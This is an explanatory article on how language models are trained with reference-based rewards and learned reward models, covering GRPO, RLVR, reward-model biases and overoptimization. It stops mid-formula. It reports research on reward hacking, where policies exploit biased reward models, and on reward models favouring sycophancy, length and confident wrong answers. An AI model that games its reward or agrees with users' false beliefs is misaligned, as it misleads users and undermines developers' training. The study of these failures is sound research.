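# Reference-based rewards and learned reward models in training language models

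## What is a reference-based reward, and how does it differ from a learned reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers that the model itself produces. The model being trained, called the policy, samples an answer to a prompt, called a rollout. A scorer gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about which answers the developers want, so the policy's behavior after training depends heavily on how the reward is produced.

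The reward used to train a language model can come from a reward model, a neural network trained on preference judgments that scores an answer without seeing a correct one. It can also come from comparing the model's output with a reference, which is a known good answer, solution or text. Lambert uses two prompts to show why both exist in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training. One is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, which has no single right answer, so a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The other is a request for the sum of all primes below 20, and one line of code can check whether the answer is 77.

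### The training loop

In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, the policy samples several rollouts for each, the scorer assigns every rollout a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the rollouts that scored well more likely. The next step starts with the changed policy. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). That makes more than five million scored answers, far more than people could read, so the scorer has to be automatic.

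Many recipes also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Papers usually call that copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to reference answers.

### How developers train a reward model

A learned reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has picked the better answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, producing 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, Guo and colleagues had their earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. They averaged the verdicts, discarded near-ties and kept 66,000 pairs.

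To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Neural networks naturally output numbers that can be negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, substitutes p = e^r, and the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Training should make the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives the loss for one pair:

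loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the rejected answer is 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and the update strongly raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer.

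The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero.

The loss also has no term for correctness or any other kind of quality. As Lambert puts it, the reward model is learning to classify which answer the annotator preferred, and any feature that helps with that classification lowers the loss. Some of these features are the reasons the answer was good, but others, such as length, only accompany good answers in the data or please annotators for reasons the developers would not endorse. Guo and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to keep length from influencing the reward model. Annotators often do prefer the better answer, so predicting their preference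 is a decent way to predict quality. But an answer can score high without being good, and a policy that trains against the score for long enough may find such answers. Raising the reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

A bad score is also hard to diagnose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the single opaque number as a weakness of this type of reward model, since it doesn't show why a response received that score.

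### Comparing a rollout with a reference

A reference-based reward has the form

r = compare(rollout, reference)

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a reward model as a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as a function of the same two inputs plus a reference. The comparison with the reference can be made by a simple rule or by a neural network, so a reward can be both reference-based and learned, as some of the methods below are.

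A reward model learns from relative choices, in which one of two answers is preferred even when both are bad. Comparing rollouts with a reference can show that all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong, but somebody has to supply a reference for every training prompt.

Developers use five main kinds of comparison:

- Symbolic equality. A program extracts the final answer from the rollout and tests whether it equals the reference mathematically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. Simpler versions compare the two strings after some tidying, or accept any number within a tolerance.
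- Edit distance. The reward rises as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the rollout into the reference falls, or it uses some related measure of string similarity. SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software, compares a proposed code change with the reference patch that developers actually merged, as the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes.
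- Word overlap. The reward counts the words or short phrases that the rollout shares with the reference. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation built such measures two decades ago to evaluate their systems, and BLEU and ROUGE are the best known.
- Probability of the reference. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the trainer then computes how probable the reference answer is, according to the policy, as the next piece of text. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable earns more, and no program has to extract or parse an answer.
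- A model judge. A language model reads the question, the reference and the rollout and decides whether the two answers agree. Yan and colleagues name Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, as one that got its training rewards from a model in this way.

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a rollout agrees with its reference. It can reject correct rollouts and accept incorrect ones.

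Verifiers usually check code by running it. Lambert's example is a function that should return Fibonacci numbers, with three tests requiring that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Each expected output is a reference for the program's behavior, so two programs with no lines in common can both pass. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), accordingly uses one symbol for the reference, whether it is an answer key or a test suite. A correct repair that looks nothing like the reference patch passes the tests but scores badly on similarity measures such as edit distance.

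Supervised fine-tuning is an older way to use a good answer, in which the model is trained to imitate the answer directly, without any reward. It needs a full text worth copying, and the model learns the steps in that text as well as the final answer. When a reward checks only the final result, the reference can be as short as "77", and the model can reach it by any method. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. The model has less freedom when the comparison covers more of its text, so a reward based on edit distance or word overlap across a whole answer is much closer to imitation.

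### From rewards to an update: GRPO

A raw reward does not determine how far to move the policy. A reward of 1 means little on a question the policy always gets right and a lot on one it nearly always gets wrong. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, the reward relative to some expectation. The earlier standard algorithm, PPO, estimates that expectation with a second neural network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average. For rollout i,

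A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy tries the prime-number question four times and only the first rollout ends in 77. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the other three each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The update then raises the probability of every token in the first rollout and lowers the probability of every token in the others, in proportion to these numbers.

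If all four rollouts had been wrong, or all four correct, every deviation would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's probability of success and G is the group size. With a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, the probability is 66%. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for the same group size.

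Graded rewards such as edit distance seldom tie, so fewer groups of samples are wasted, but GRPO can amplify noise in these rewards. It divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which discards their scale. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. If the differences in the second set are just noise in the scorer, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

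GRPO can use rewards from either a learned reward model or a reference, so the choice between them is separate from the choice of algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* itself used GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 rollouts per question. It described GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group as a natural fit for reward models, which are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

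### RLVR and DeepSeek-R1

Training with checkable rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Tülu 3* for one stage of an openly published training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the objective that developers already used with reward models, including the penalty on drift, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. This function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert traces the practice of rewarding correct answers through several projects from 2022 and 2023, and *Tülu 3* made it part of training a general-purpose model.

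The team nearly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but the two names cover slightly different sets of rewards. Besides two sets of maths problems, they trained on instructions with constraints that a program can check without a reference answer, so RLVR doesn't always need a reference. A reward based on word overlap does use a reference, but it doesn't verify that the answer is correct.

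In the first results, this stage modestly raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. At 70 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K did not change. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward on GSM8K. They found that the verified reward alone did better and that the mixture gave noisier averages across their other tests. The reward model was still useful elsewhere in training, because the PPO runs worked best when the second network, which estimates expected reward, started as a copy of it.

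Much larger gains followed within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version that September. The paper described a model trained only on rule-based rewards. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked maths answers against the known result and ran code against test cases, and the other checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

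Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because they observed in their own runs that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL". They add that retraining such models takes substantial computing power and complicates the pipeline. The scale of training matters because a reward model that is reliable for a few hundred steps may no longer be reliable after ten thousand.

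DeepSeek-R1 also had to write well and behave safely, so Guo and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used these only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage mixed several rewards, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward models, but they were mostly on tasks where no reference was available. Guo and colleagues describe finding a dependable reward for writing as an open problem.

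By late 2026 the approach is standard for training reasoning models. Gupta and Joshi write that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models, and Bay and Yearick call GRPO the workhorse of this kind of training. Lambert's chapter lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone and notes that these models still train heavily on human preferences. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many developers now use a third source of reward for open-ended tasks, a written list of criteria that a judging model checks one by one.

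## Which unintended preferences do learned reward models pick up?

Researchers have found that learned reward models respond to many things besides the quality of an answer: length, lists and other formatting, agreement with the user, confident wording, vagueness, jargon, the position of an option in a list, and the writing style of particular language models. Researchers say a reward model "prefers" the answer it scores higher.

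### When a preference counts as a bias

People sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. Someone who asks how to appeal a tax decision needs more words than someone who asks for a date, so a reward model should score the longer answer higher in the first case. A correlation between length and reward therefore doesn't show a bias by itself, and researchers need some standard to compare the reward model with.

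One standard for judging whether a preference is unintended is correctness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) keep an answer's correctness fixed and change only the feature they are testing. They allow a reward model to consider length, but extra words alone should not lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This standard works well for questions with checkable answers and badly for everything else.

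The other standard is human judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices of people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. If people choose the version with bullet points 80% of the time, a good reward model should choose it about as often, and only the excess counts as bias. This standard covers open-ended questions, but it treats people's own weaknesses as correct. For example, annotators in some datasets mark down answers that express doubt. A reward model that does the same meets this standard, even though it may rank a confident wrong answer above a correct one that expresses doubt.

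In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a spurious feature as one that carries no further information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known. They also point out that no amount of preference data can determine which features meet this definition, because many different reward functions explain the same choices. If every longer answer in a dataset is also more complete, a model that rewards length fits the data as well as one that rewards completeness. To tell the two apart, researchers have to construct pairs in which the longer answer isn't more complete.

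### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models were trained with the same procedure on different base models. The best of the three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a standard test of reward models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

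For the length test, they had a Llama model solve each GSM8K maths problem 100 times, and took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model free of length bias should pick the correct solution equally often with and without the padding. The first two columns of figures below show how often each reward model picked the correct solution, and the other two show results of tests described later.

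| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
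| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. Its accuracy rose to 84% when the correct solution was padded, because it was picking the longer text. The same padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a model scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

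The newer models penalized extra words that were padding in a maths solution, but they did not penalize length in general. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for DeBERTa). Some of that may be legitimate, since the longer answers there may also be better.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

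Formatting and vocabulary are harder to isolate than length, because a writer who adds technical terms to an answer usually changes other things as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. In one example about exercise, the plain version has "healthy blood pressure" where the jargon version has "hemodynamic homeostasis".

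They made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, which they define as many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs. They measured skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and miscalibration, the share in which its ranking differs from the human majority's.

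Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, and they disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the models' choices on jargon were no use for predicting what people wanted. The models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. On length, the models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people chose it in 33.7%. Fein and colleagues found that later models penalized padding. The contrast fits their account of overcorrection, although the two tests use different kinds of question.

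For lists, by contrast, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people mostly chose it too. By the human standard, this preference is largely legitimate, but it can still displace judgment of the content. According to *SteerRM* (2026), the benchmark *RM-Bench* found that many reward models perform close to chance in its hard setting, which controls for style.

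The human majority was often narrow for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Their rate of 71.9% for length implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority. The same calculation gives 57% for vagueness, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. Outside judges were unanimous on about a third of the jargon pairs, so the gap on jargon is probably more reliable than the gap on length.

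### Confident wording

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and stated others flatly. They argue that a reward model which is competent at a task should rank the four combinations like this:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The ordering allows a penalty for hedging on a correct answer. It rules out a penalty so large that a flat wrong answer wins.

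The reward models violated it often. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, which is below chance. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one in 0.7% of cases. There were exceptions, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

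Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 100% of the maths questions, both where it had ranked the options correctly and where it had ranked them wrongly. Its penalty for hedging on these questions was therefore unrelated to whether it could answer them. Such a penalty might be justified if it applied only to questions that the model could answer reliably.

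A second test attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the most reward. A well-calibrated model would give the most reward to high confidence on questions it gets right and to low confidence on the others. The correlation between the highest-reward label and whether the model got the question right was 0.35 for the best model and zero for DeBERTa.

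### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, added a line where the user suggests an answer, and checked which option scored highest. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored it highest between 24% and 63% of the time (last column of the table). Using only questions the model could answer matters because deferring to the user is reasonable when it can't.

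The models generally agreed more often when the user was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones. DeBERTa was an exception, agreeing with right and wrong suggestions about equally often (60% and 63%).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured the same tendency on full responses. For each question with a false user belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then compared the reward models' average scores for the two groups. The endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, while the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts.

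Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a milder form of agreement, in which answers validate the user's opinion or mirror the user's language, on questions such as whether modern art is lazy. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. Apparently, a reward model can side with a user who gets the facts wrong even if it is no more susceptible to flattery than people are.

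### Answer position and writing style

Language models that compare two answers often favor whichever comes first or last. A standard reward model can't have that bias because it reads one answer at a time, but its scores can depend on where the correct option appears in a list within the question. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how accuracy changed. The standard deviation across positions ranged from under 1 point for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to 28 points for DeBERTa on maths. When the options were listed in a plain sentence, DeBERTa favored the last and the newer models tended to favor the first. Few chat prompts look like these questions, so this bias probably matters less in practice than the others.

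The bias toward particular models' writing needs a more involved measure. For a response y to a prompt x, Fein and colleagues compute how probable a language model m finds the text, per byte:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They then subtract the median of the same quantity over nine other language models, so a positive result means that the text is more typical of m than of the others. They correlate this difference with the reward. Over 4,800 responses, the average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in absolute value, but individual models stood out. Text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

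This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because the comparison doesn't control for answer quality. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns high probability to good answers, even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation. The correlations remained significant after changes to the panel and the normalization, which rules out some artifacts but not the effect of answer quality.

This list is probably incomplete, since most of these studies looked for biases that researchers had already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations automatically and identified six potential biases from only 50 pairs of responses.

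### Where the biases come from

Some unintended preferences come from the annotators. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few interpretable features, and then estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning at equal length. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users preferred definitive, unqualified answers. These are correlations, and they come from subjective questions, because the researchers had filtered out questions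 with objectively correct answers. Still, they make it unsurprising that reward models give hedged answers lower scores.

Annotators' preferences also differ between datasets. Reddit users like slang and jokes, while HH-RLHF's annotators don't. LMArena's visitors vote heavily against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a model that deflects unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals.

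A reward model may learn to prefer agreement with the user from raters' choices in at least two ways. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may choose the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that looks true. They conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

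They also show how such choices turn into rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comparison depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, so a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement. Suppose one agreeing answer faces ten correcting ones. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, which contributes log-odds of +0.41 each, and loses to the tenth 99% of the time, which contributes −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher on average, even though raters leaned toward agreement in nine of the ten match-ups.

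A second source of unintended preferences is features that correlate with quality in the training data, or that merely appear more often in the chosen answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind their four reward models. Annotators had chosen the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it. On pairs the researchers constructed, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

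The training data explains some of these preferences better than others. For lists, the 65.5% share is a clear signal for a model to learn from, and people also preferred lists in the constructed pairs. For jargon, the share is only 54.4%, yet the reward models picked the jargon version more than twice as often as people did. For length and vagueness, the correlation in the training labels was close to the one for people on the constructed pairs, so the labels don't obviously explain the models' stronger preference. The paper's interpretation is that reward models amplify subtle patterns in the data. It also shows that new data can shift some of the preferences. Further training on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, in which the rejected answer had the feature, reduced disagreement with people by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. Disagreement fell by only 3 points for length,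 which is within the margin of error, and rose slightly for lists and agreement.

Benchmarks can contain the same patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search for surface features that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2. Markdown headers were predictive in the factuality questions, as was a didactic opening in the maths questions. A reward model may therefore get some of its benchmark accuracy from the shortcuts that the benchmark should expose.

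The third source is the language model from which a reward model starts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with models built on Meta's Llama, models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher and words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom", lower. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preferences, and their top answers were variations of "Love" and "Freedom", respectively.

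Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models assign to these words, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). But no annotator put this preference into the data, so cleaning the data would not remove it.

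### Projecting a bias out of the activations

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and Fein and colleagues propose a correction that leaves its parameters alone. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents the whole answer as a vector of numbers, h. They collect these vectors for two sets of answers that differ in one feature, for instance verbose and concise solutions to the same problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for the feature. They then remove that direction from every new vector:

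h_new = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the reward changes by −α (p · h)(w · p). The correction is large when the answer shows the feature strongly and the final layer gives it a large weight. Suppose α = 1, w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The verbose answer loses 1.5 points of reward and the concise one loses 0.5, which cancels a one-point advantage for verbosity.

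This treatment reduced the length and hedging biases. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones held steady. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is roughly its real ability on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. The average penalty for a hedge fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Position bias shrank greatly in DeBERTa and modestly or not at all in the other models.

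The corrections had small side effects on average. The length correction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it unchanged. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's calibration from 0.27 to 0.10, while removing half of each raised it to 0.33.

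Sycophancy was hard to remove. On the maths questions, projecting out the direction for agreement made AllenAI-Llama-8B go along with wrong suggestions more often, 89% of the time instead of 76%. It also made correct suggestions less helpful. Before the change, they led the model to the right answer on 96% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but afterwards on only 28%. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. It scored between 0.49 and 0.61 in four of the five models, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.77 in the fifth. The two kinds of agreement have similar activations in these models, so removing one tends to remove the other.

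Fein and colleagues put writing style in the same resistant group, arguing that it is entangled with content and varies with the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker. Their classifier's scores for detecting style fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62 after they removed one direction, a result fairly similar to the one for length.

Other corrections work on individual neurons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppress fewer than 2% of them. Any correction aimed at a single feature leaves the other biases in place. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length during training produced shorter but overconfident answers.

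## What happens when a policy is trained against a biased reward model?

A reward model bias that changes few rankings on a benchmark can still change most of what a policy writes, because training can reward the favored trait at every step.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to any answer that contains a bulleted list, whatever its quality, and the policy uses lists in 5% of its answers. If the trainer samples 16 rollouts per prompt, about 56% of the groups will contain at least one list. In a group of four equally good rollouts, the one with a list might score 3.1 and the others 3.0. Because GRPO discards the scale of the rewards, the rollout with the list gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in the prime-number example. The update makes lists slightly more common, so the next batch has more lists and more groups in which they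 get an advantage.

Rollouts usually differ in quality too, often by much more than 0.1 points. But if quality is unrelated to whether a rollout contains a list, those differences cancel out over thousands of prompts, while the extra 0.1 always favors lists. This effect fades once nearly every rollout contains a list, because most groups then have no rollouts without one to compare against. A bias toward length doesn't fade in this way, since one rollout in a group is almost always longer than the rest.

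The penalty on drift, where developers use one, restrains this growth. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against drift is, in the standard formula that Lamparth and colleagues use,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

A bonus of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.1 / τ). With τ = 0.02, the value in their experiment, the factor is 148, and lists go from 5% of answers to 89%. With τ = 0.1, lists reach only 12.5%, but the stronger penalty also limits real improvements. These figures are only illustrative, because actual runs stop before they reach this optimum and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective strength of the penalty.

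### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

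They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a drift penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between an answer's probability after optimization and before it. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

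- R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning
- R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has returned to its starting quality. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held for n up to 60,000.

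Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the score increases. The expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), so if the noise has half the variance of quality, quality improves by two-thirds as much as the score. For true quality to fall, the errors must take some other form, such as growing larger on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

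Larger proxies and more preference data both led to higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score reached at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

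The gold model defined quality in this experiment, so the labels had no errors. The fall came entirely from the proxies learning those labels imperfectly. Human annotators' biases would add to the problem, and this kind of test can't measure them.

The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

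How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much preference data the reward model learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so the most it can do is identify the best of them. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. A policy with a KL divergence of K from its start can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of these limits applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

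√min(log M, K)

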